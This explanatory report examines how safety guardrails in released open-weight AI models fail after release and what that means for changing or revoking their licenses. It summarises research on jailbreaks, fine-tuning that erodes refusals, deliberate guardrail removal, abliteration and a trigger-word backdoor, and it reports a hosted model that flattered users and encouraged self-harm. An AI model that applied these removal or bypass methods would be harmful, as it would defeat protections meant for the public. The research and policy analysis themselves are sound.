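# Guardrail failure in released AI models as a reason to modify or restrict their use

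## Released models, guardrails and licenses

A company that trains an AI model can keep it on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download. Companies that publish usually build in guardrails first, such as training the model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and attach a license that sets out what others may do with it. The guardrails can still fail after release. A business might retrain the model for its own purposes and weaken the refusals without noticing, or someone might remove them on purpose. Is the developer then allowed to change the terms of the license, or to stop the use altogether?

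Under standard open source licenses, people who have received permission to use a model usually keep that permission. In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) argued for AI licenses that would let the developer require an update, add restrictions or withdraw permission, citing deficient guardrails as one reason. Whether that reason is good enough depends partly on what a guardrail is and who caused it to fail. It also matters that no license can make it possible to take back a published model.

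### Weights and copies

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and for the leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

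Someone who has downloaded a released model can also change it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. It costs little by comparison because it adjusts existing weights, and it is the ordinary way to fit a general model to a particular job, such as working in a minority language or drafting legal documents. The result is a derivative model. People also make derivatives by merging the weights of two models, or by compressing a model so that it runs on smaller machines. Many of them publish their derivatives, which other people then fine-tune. After a few rounds, there are derivatives the original developer has never heard of, made in countries where it does no business. Everyone who uses, changes or passes on the model after its release is a downstream user.

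A released model is one whose weights anyone can download. Much of the literature calls it an open-weight model. Developers often loosely call such models open source, though most are released without their training code and data. A hosted model is available only through its provider's servers, by way of an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API without giving them the weights, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that these customers can override guardrails too. But the provider still holds the weights and can close the account. People can use a released model without going through its developer's service, though the developer, or any other firm with the servers for it, may also host it.

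In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

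A provider can also switch off a hosted model entirely. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing access for all users. Anthropic believed that a reported way around Fable 5's guardrails had prompted the order. It objected that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that both models were off by late that evening.

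In April 2024, Microsoft released a model called WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face under the Apache license, then promptly deleted it because it had not gone through toxicity testing, a check for abusive or hateful output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and were sharing them. Gagnon and colleagues observe that Microsoft could not withdraw the license from these people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removing a model from hosting platforms as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version helps the users who choose to install it. But the developer can't ensure that either measure reaches every copy. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from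 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says developers also lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve guardrails as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

It is less clear how many people can use a stray copy. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and SecureWorld's *Alert*, a piece in the security trade press, said anyone could run it on consumer-grade hardware. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that running and fine-tuning the largest released models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. That seems more realistic for frontier models, but it is only partly reassuring, because a well-resourced group can alter a model once and publish the result for everyone else.

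### Kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is a technical measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful or unwanted output. Developers usually combine several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Some guardrails are part of the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights also gets them. The rest consist of software, instructions or staff around the model. These do not come with the weights, and a downstream user who wants them has to rebuild them.

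Refusal training is the guardrail that most users have encountered. After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of good behavior and on human ratings of its answers, which shifts the weights toward answers that people rate highly. For a dangerous request, that means a refusal. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so every copy includes it. It has no off switch, but anyone who can alter the weights can weaken it. Only the provider, and perhaps customers with fine-tuning access, can alter the weights of a hosted model, while anyone can alter those of a released model.

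Developers can also filter the training data. A model trained on many virology papers may be more helpful to someone planning to misuse biology, so a developer might leave those papers out. This guardrail stays in place when the weights are released, and users can't switch it off because the model never learned the material. A downstream user who wants that knowledge has to add it, by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or supplying documents while it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training. However, filtering has a narrower reach than refusal training, because it is better at removing a broad field of knowledge than at preventing a behavior such as abusive language. It can also remove useful knowledge.

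A system prompt is a standing instruction, in ordinary language, that whoever operates the model places before each user's request. It might tell a shop's assistant to discuss only the shop's products and never to promise a discount. The model processes the prompt again with each request and doesn't store it in the weights. A developer can publish a recommended system prompt with a released model, and the person who runs the model can edit or remove it.

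Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check a request before the main model receives it and check the answer before the user sees it. They work well against accidental harm and ordinary misuse. A provider of a hosted model can run them on every exchange and adjust them as soon as someone finds a gap. Developers can also ship filters with released weights. Casper and colleagues consider this worthwhile, but call such filters trivial for a user to disable. A small company with no bad intentions might leave them out because they require extra computing power.

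The last kind is account monitoring. A provider can ask customers to identify themselves, record their requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around the model's guardrails, and said that the policy harmed its relations with customers. None of these measures come with a downloaded model. A firm that runs a released model as a service can monitor its own customers, but the original developer can't, and a person who runs the model at home doesn't need an account with any provider.

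GLM-5.3, which Z.ai introduced in August 2026 as the successor to GLM-5.2, had guardrails both in the model itself and in the systems around it. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners, then opened its API more widely, and finally published the full weights. All of these guardrails could operate while Z.ai ran the model. Only the training is certain to be present in a downloaded copy, and Z.ai can no longer adjust it there.

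### How guardrails fail

A guardrail has failed when it no longer prevents what its developer meant it to prevent. This can happen in four ways after release, which differ in whether anyone changed the weights and whether anyone intended the failure.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's guardrails by accident. An insurer might fine-tune a released model on its own harmless claims correspondence, and the model might get better at writing to policyholders but also start answering some dangerous requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues report that benign, commonly used datasets have had this effect. The insurer may never find out, because people using a claims assistant are unlikely to make such requests.

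People remove a model's guardrails deliberately by fine-tuning it on dangerous questions, each paired with an answer that complies, until it stops refusing. They then upload the result under a label such as "uncensored". Casper and colleagues count thousands of released text models fine-tuned specifically to disable guardrails.

Users can bypass a guardrail without changing the model's weights by wording a request so that the guardrail does not catch it, which is known as a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as a request in Morse code and a harmful task split into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they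 had ten attempts. Jailbreaks can also have low stakes, as in Gagnon and colleagues' example of a car dealership whose chatbot offered Chevrolets for a dollar.

Users can bypass guardrails on both hosted and released models. The provider of a hosted model can block a trick for everyone at once, but a trick that works on a released model keeps working on every copy that isn't updated. A guardrail that some users bypass still applies to everyone else, unlike one that has been removed from the model.

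Guardrails also fail when people use a model in conditions the guardrails weren't built for. Refusal training draws mostly on the languages that dominate the training data, and researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little presence there, many of them spoken in the Global South. A health charity that deploys an unmodified model in one of these languages is using it honestly, but its users get less protection than English speakers because the developer did not prepare for that use. Attackers exploit the same weakness to bypass guardrails, translating a forbidden request into Swahili to get an answer.

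A guardrail failure is easy to confuse with a use that the developer dislikes. Gagnon and colleagues imagine a model that analyzes how people move, released to help prevent workplace accidents, that others use for mass surveillance by identifying people from their gait. This unforeseen use is perhaps a good reason to act, but no guardrail has failed, because the model never had one against surveillance. Their paper lists unforeseen uses and guardrail deficiencies as separate grounds for changing a license.

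A derivative model on Hugging Face may answer dangerous questions because someone wanted it to, or as a side effect of fine-tuning it to write better French. It may not be possible to tell which from the weights alone. A developer who wants to treat careless users differently from malicious ones will need other evidence, such as the label on the upload or the fine-tuning data.

In all four failures, the guardrail worked at least under the conditions its developer had in mind. Some models had no guardrail, or no effective one, when they were released. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release and found that its guardrails allowed assistance with the development of software exploits by AI agents, without anyone needing to remove or erode them. WizardLM 2 is a different case, since Microsoft had skipped the test that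 would have shown whether the model had a problem.

People can disagree about whether a guardrail is missing or just weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that Z.ai had released that model "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai had described several layers of them. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the guardrails between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks did not succeed against guarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. If their figures are accurate, the model had guardrails, but they were very easy to bypass. Gagnon and colleagues class both missing and easily bypassed guardrails as "guardrail deficiencies". The difference matters for a developer who wants to act against its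 licensees, because a guardrail missing at release is the developer's own omission, which the licensees did not cause.

### What a license does

A license is a permission with conditions. The licensor, usually the developer, allows the licensee to do things it would otherwise claim a right to forbid. For a model, these are mainly running it, passing it on, and making and distributing derivatives. Revocation means that the licensor withdraws this permission even though the licensee has broken no condition.

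Guardrails act on what a model produces, whoever is using it, whereas a license governs what people may do with the model. A license gives the licensor grounds for complaint, but it has no effect on someone who ignores it and whom the licensor cannot find. A guardrail failure and a license breach can each occur without the other. Fine-tuning every refusal out of a model released under the MIT license breaks none of the license's terms. If a model's license forbids using it to offer medical advice, anyone who does so is in breach even if every guardrail is working.

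The MIT license is the simplest of the permissive licenses, which were developed for ordinary software. It lets anyone use, change, sell and share the material for any purpose, provided that they keep the copyright notice and license text with it. Apache 2.0 is longer and grants similarly broad rights, along with a license to the relevant patents. Both disclaim liability for harm that results from using the material. Neither restricts what the licensee may use the model for or lets the licensor withdraw permission at will. Many developers chose these licenses for their models because they were already standard for code.

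Other licenses forbid certain uses. The best-developed family is the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which began with a 2019 initiative. The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, lists the thirteen use restrictions in the version for models. Among other things, they forbid exploiting minors, impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and predicting from a person's profile that they will commit a crime. Some restrictions are precise, while others are broad, such as the ban on any use that violates an applicable law. OpenRAIL versions otherwise let people use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The image generator Stable Diffusion has this type of license.

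Anyone who distributes a RAIL-licensed model or a derivative of it must include at least the same restrictions in their own terms. A person who receives the fifth derivative should therefore be under the same prohibitions as the person who downloaded the original, even though the guardrails may not have carried over. The rest of the license does not have to carry over. However, none of the thirteen restrictions mentions guardrails. They forbid many of the things a person might do with a model after removing its refusals, but they don't forbid removing them. The restrictions also date from the model's release, and Gagnon and colleagues object that no developer can know that early everything it will want to forbid.

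All of these licenses assume that the licensor holds rights it can license. The Turing Way describes it as an open question whether copyright covers model weights, since US law protects works of human authorship and an automated process produces the weights. Many organizations take a calculated risk and proceed as if copyright applies.

Some developers now write their own licenses. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the license of MiniMax M3, another released model, prohibits some uses and requires companies above a revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and its predecessors under the MIT license but released GLM-5.3 under a custom one. The new license requires a company to pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use of the model if the company sells access to models as a service and its group takes in more than 10 billion US dollars over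 any twelve months. The change doesn't apply to earlier models, so anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 still has it under the MIT license, whether or not they have removed any of its guardrails.

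## How ordinary fine-tuning and new uses weaken guardrails

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. Later researchers confirmed the effect but found that its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the training settings, only some of which the licensee controls.

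### The 2023 experiments

The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. They gave each model all 330 before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

Data designed to break the guardrail had the largest effects. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% in Llama. Ten such examples were nearly as effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost less than 20 cents to train on. The researchers also wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the assistant called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent tasks. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged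 these conversations, but training on them raised the rate from zero to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama.

The researchers then tested ordinary training data. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and for Llama from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images, raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%. These rates are far below those for the harmful data, but they rose without anyone trying to weaken the guardrails.

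The researchers had used Meta's recommended settings for Llama, and departing from them generally increased the damage. A higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each training step, made the model less safe, as did a smaller batch size, which bases each step on fewer examples. More passes through the data did not necessarily make it less safe. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a modest overall failure rate can hide a serious failure in one area.

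### What later work confirmed and corrected

Guardrails in newer models have not proved sturdier. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families on only 100 examples from Alpaca. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 with Google's Gemma on narrower tasks. Both groups used the benchmark from the 2023 work but different AI judges, so their results are only roughly comparable.

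| Source | Model | Harmless data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries of chat messages | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mathematics problems | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Summaries of chat messages | 1.8% | 2.0% |
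| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |

Fine-tuning on the same chat summaries badly damaged Llama's guardrail but left Gemma's almost intact. A licensee who has fine-tuned one model safely can't assume that the same data will be safe for another.

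The 2026 figures are alarming, but they come from rather aggressive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues made five passes through the data at two and a half times the learning rate that Meta had recommended for Llama 2. Their Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A business would probably notice a decline like that and start again. But Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU and its guardrail failed almost as badly as Llama's, so good general performance doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests.

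The damage was much smaller with LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to a small set of adjustments instead of changing every weight freely. After 100 examples, both models gave harmful answers slightly less often than before fine-tuning (2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen). After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. LoRA seems to delay the weakening of the guardrails more than it prevents it, at least in Llama.

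Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argued that poor training choices cause much of the loss of safety from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and found that it gave unsafe answers to about 16% of harmful prompts. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings reduced this to about 5%, with similar performance on ordinary tasks. The choice of data also mattered, since Alpaca produced a rate of 18.5%, while ORCA, another collection of instructions, produced 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. A weakness of these figures is that they rely on keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning inevitably destroys refusals.

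These researchers all did their own fine-tuning, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. Eight of those models scored an average of 4.9 points worse on safety than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. That average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because one of the eight was the version from before Meta's instruction training, which scored 17.5 points worse. Of the other seven, five were between one and six points worse, one was 14 points worse, and one was six points better. One of those five was a model whose refusals someone had deliberately targeted. A group of Qwen derivatives showed no average loss of safety, though they became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

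These results are much milder than the laboratory ones. They concern very small models, and the researchers favored well-documented derivatives, whose makers may be more careful than most. But they come closer to ordinary practice than the other evidence here, and in them most fine-tuning weakens the guardrail a little and some weakens it a lot. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of degradation in models that process sound.

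### Why refusals are fragile

Researchers have proposed several mostly compatible explanations for why fine-tuning weakens guardrails. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts them into those about the model and those about the data. This division is useful for assigning fault because the developer decides how deeply to build in the refusals, while the licensee usually picks the data.

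#### Safety training mainly shapes the opening words

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. One that opens with "Sure, here is" will probably comply. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by changing little more than the opening, which Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment in their 2024 paper. The reasoning is a matter of simple probability:

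P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given that first token)

Training can make a full harmful answer very unlikely just by making its opening unlikely. The model remains as likely as before to continue once it has started, so anything that restores the opening also restores the rest of the answer. Ordinary safety training isn't particularly likely to change this, because the people who write its example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop and refuse.

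There is quite strong evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful test instructions. When researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of each answer from the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The token probabilities of the two versions along harmful answers also differed most at the start.

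Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of those same opening tokens most. When the researchers trained Llama on harmful examples, the training error was largest on those tokens, so the weights changed quickly to reduce it. Six training steps raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. To check whether the opening tokens also mattered with harmless data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the chat summaries again, this time penalizing changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens. The rate ended at 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the penalty, and the model learned to summarize almost as well.

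Gemma's refusals were as formulaic as Llama's, opening with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, yet fine-tuning on the chat summaries barely weakened its guardrails. Shallow refusals make a guardrail easy to damage, but they don't determine whether a given dataset will damage it.

#### Refusal shares its weights with other skills

A model's refusals share weights with its other abilities, so training it for a new task can disrupt the refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, made the guardrail collapse. Removing a similar share of other weights left the model's abilities intact.

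That finding raises a puzzle. If safety depends on a small set of directions among billions in which the weights could move, training on mathematics should almost always miss them. Springer and colleagues answer that it may miss them at the first step but can curve toward them afterward. Their argument starts from an approximation of the harm that a small change in the weights, Δθ, does to a safety skill:

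harm ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's answers change when the weights move in each direction. It is large in a few sensitive directions and close to zero in most others, so a change to the weights does serious harm only if it has a component along the sensitive ones. Under the paper's assumptions, that component grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. Harm depends on the square of the component, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply this minimum by sixteen.

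This would explain why a guardrail can seem fine and then fail suddenly. But the proof assumes a model that starts out meeting its developer's safety aims exactly, and it covers only early training, so it shouldn't be used to forecast the results of a long training run. In the 2023 experiments, more passes through the data did not reliably do more harm, and the Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained in full was slightly less harmful after 5,000 examples than after 100.

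Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the model favored a refusing or a compliant first word, to see what fine-tuning on harmless data had changed. The signal for refusal was still there after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance now rose in earlier layers and ended higher, overriding the refusal. When the researchers started the model's answers with "I'm sorry", the rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model with extensive extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less.

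They also copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original lean toward refusal. They take this as evidence that the final layer is responsible. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the final layer's output determines the next word almost directly, so copying it would restore most of the old behavior wherever the damage was. The layer-by-layer readings and the effect of the apology are more persuasive.

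#### Similar data may do more damage

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a guardrail is weaker when the developer's safety examples resemble the licensee's data. They hypothesized that a guardrail built on a narrow range of examples fits that range too closely, so new training on similar material easily disrupts it.

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own guardrails. They taught base versions of Llama 2 to follow instructions and added safety examples that were as similar as possible to the later task, as different as possible from it, or chosen at random. They counted examples as similar to the task if both produced similar internal activity in a model without safety training. They then fine-tuned each version on harmless data and tested it.

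With 5,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the later task, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time if its safety data resembled the later task's data and 39.7% if it didn't. For the larger model, fine-tuned on chat summaries, the figures were 80.3% and 70.0%. Similar safety data usually leads to more harmful answers, as the theory predicts, but the effect is modest. The larger model with dissimilar safety data was already about six points safer on average before the harmless fine-tuning, which may account for part of the gap. One exception to the pattern is the smaller model with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, which gave harmful answers 56.3% of the time with randomly selected safety data and 48.3% with similar data.

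The amount of safety data, which only the developer can choose, seems to have mattered at least as much. When the smaller model was trained on all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples, its rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any selection of 5,000.

Kim and colleagues found contrary evidence. ORCA, the collection that did almost no damage in their tests, was also the most similar to a public safety dataset. This suggests that similarity can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't refute Hsiung and colleagues, who measured similarity differently, and all of Kim and colleagues' similarity scores were very low.

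The form of the data may matter more than its topic. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless Alpaca questions that asked for lists. In the smaller model with the full safety set, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 69.7%, while 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 64.0%. In the larger model, the harmful examples raised the rate more than the lists did, but the lists still raised it from 9.0% to 67.7%. An ordinary review of training data for dangerous content would not catch these questions.

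Careful selection of training examples does not guarantee safety either. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how much each one pushed the weights in the same direction as harmful training data, then fine-tuned Llama on only the 100 that did so least. Its rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Bad examples make the damage worse, but under these harsh settings it occurred even without them.

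### The same weights in a new use

A guardrail can also fail in an unaltered model when the licensee uses the model in a way the developer didn't prepare for. Tse and colleagues note that a change in the deployment environment, such as a new domain, new users or less oversight, can alter a model's risks even if its capabilities stay the same.

In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo under several system prompts before fine-tuning it. With the standard prompt for Alpaca, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 5.5% of the test instructions, about 18 of the 330. With a prompt telling it to be an absolutely obedient agent, it gave none. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to resist that sort of role-play. If so, the guardrail worked against a trick the developer had expected but occasionally failed under an ordinary prompt.

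Settings that control how the model picks its words can matter far more. A model usually has several plausible next tokens, and whoever runs it decides how randomly it chooses among them. In 2024 Qi and colleagues sampled answers from an unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat under many such settings and obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the test instructions. They were attacking the model, so the figure doesn't estimate what an ordinary business would see. But a writing app that turns up the randomness for variety and offers several drafts does a milder version of the same thing.

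If refusals are shallow and depend largely on opening with words like "I cannot", they may also be less reliable when a model is used in a new language or given tools. An answer in Swahili begins with other words, and an AI agent may begin with a command to a program instead of a sentence. This is an inference from English chat experiments, and Guo and colleagues leave other languages to future research, but it fits the known weakness of refusals in languages with little training data.

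A developer's idea of a dangerous request may not fit a specialist field. A hospital pharmacist, for example, has good reason to ask which dose of a drug is lethal. If the hospital writes a system prompt telling the model to answer such questions and later opens the same service to patients, the guardrail will fail to protect some of them, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The hospital is better placed than the developer to foresee this, since only the hospital knows that patients will use the service.

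### What a careful licensee can test

In the basic test, the licensee gives the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, with the same system prompt, and counts how many it answers. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt constant because a change in it could otherwise be mistaken for damage from the training. They based their requests on the developers' own lists of prohibited uses. A licensee can usefully do the same with the use restrictions in its license, reporting results for each category separately.

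A good test also covers more than refusals. Han and Takahashi scored models on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests and general ability. Without the last two, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. The licensee should test the model as the public will use it, in the users' language, with the tools connected and at the intended settings, and should run each request several times. If the test scores answers by keyword, someone should read a sample, because an answer can contain an apology and still provide what was requested. Software such as *SafeTune* (2026), a library for auditing and repairing safety drift in fine-tuned models, can do some of this work.

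Passing a safety test does not prove that a model is safe, particularly if the licensee started with a version modified by a stranger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three nonsense words. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test instructions without the words and 63.3% with them. A licensee who doesn't know the words is unlikely to find such a fault, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing it.

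Licensees can't run some checks themselves. To measure how closely its data resembles the developer's safety examples, a licensee would need access to those examples, and Hsiung and colleagues recommend that developers keep them private so that attackers can't imitate them. The developer could run that check for a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model, but it normally doesn't see the data a licensee uses to fine-tune a released model.

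A bad result doesn't by itself show that the licensee was careless. Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended settings with popular, harmless data, and Llama's refusals still weakened. A licensee that does the same has done nothing unusual, and the developer left the guardrail fragile. The case against the licensee is much stronger if it never ran the comparison, or ran it, saw the increase and deployed the model anyway.

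## How guardrails are removed on purpose and how far altered copies spread

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can ruin its guardrails or barely affect them. People who set out to remove the guardrails get more consistent results because they can keep trying until the model stops refusing. One person can now afford to do this, even with a leading released model, and anyone without the skill can download a copy that someone else has altered.

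People remove guardrails by fine-tuning a model on dangerous requests or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals without further training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, traces abliteration to a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Neither method adds much to what the model knows, so the danger of an altered copy depends largely on the abilities of the original.

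### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much dangerous capability a model's guardrails suppress. It defines effective dangerous capability as a model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between a model with its guardrails and the same model without them. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses has no effective dangerous capability until someone removes the refusals.

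The most direct test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. The researchers knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could be a security risk in itself. They multiplied two simpler measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are generally harmless, but a model that answers them well probably also has more dangerous knowledge. Models rarely refuse them, but in case one did, the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. To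 measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of an AI model and used another AI model to judge whether each answer complied.

In an invented example, a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Someone then removes its guardrails, and compliance rises to 95% while accuracy stays the same. Its effective dangerous capability is now 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the safety gap is the difference between the two results, 0.63.

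The researchers measured the gap in five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights in a model). Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. With their guardrails intact, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, and effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for all but a 70-billion-parameter model that complied far more often. Without guardrails, the models complied with up to 95% of requests and were about as accurate as before.

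The gap widened with model size because the refusals had hidden the growth in knowledge. If the smallest and largest models both went from 5% to 95% compliance, for example, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. A developer who tests only the guarded version of each new model could conclude that its releases are no more dangerous than before, even as the altered copies become steadily more useful to an attacker. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had tested their models with the guardrails removed.

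The trend is more reliable than the exact values. A model that knew nothing and never refused would still score 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. The two measurements also come from different questions, and the researchers acknowledge that multiplying them may give too high a score if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. Growing a pathogen is also much harder than answering a multiple-choice question about it, and the researchers studied only two model families.

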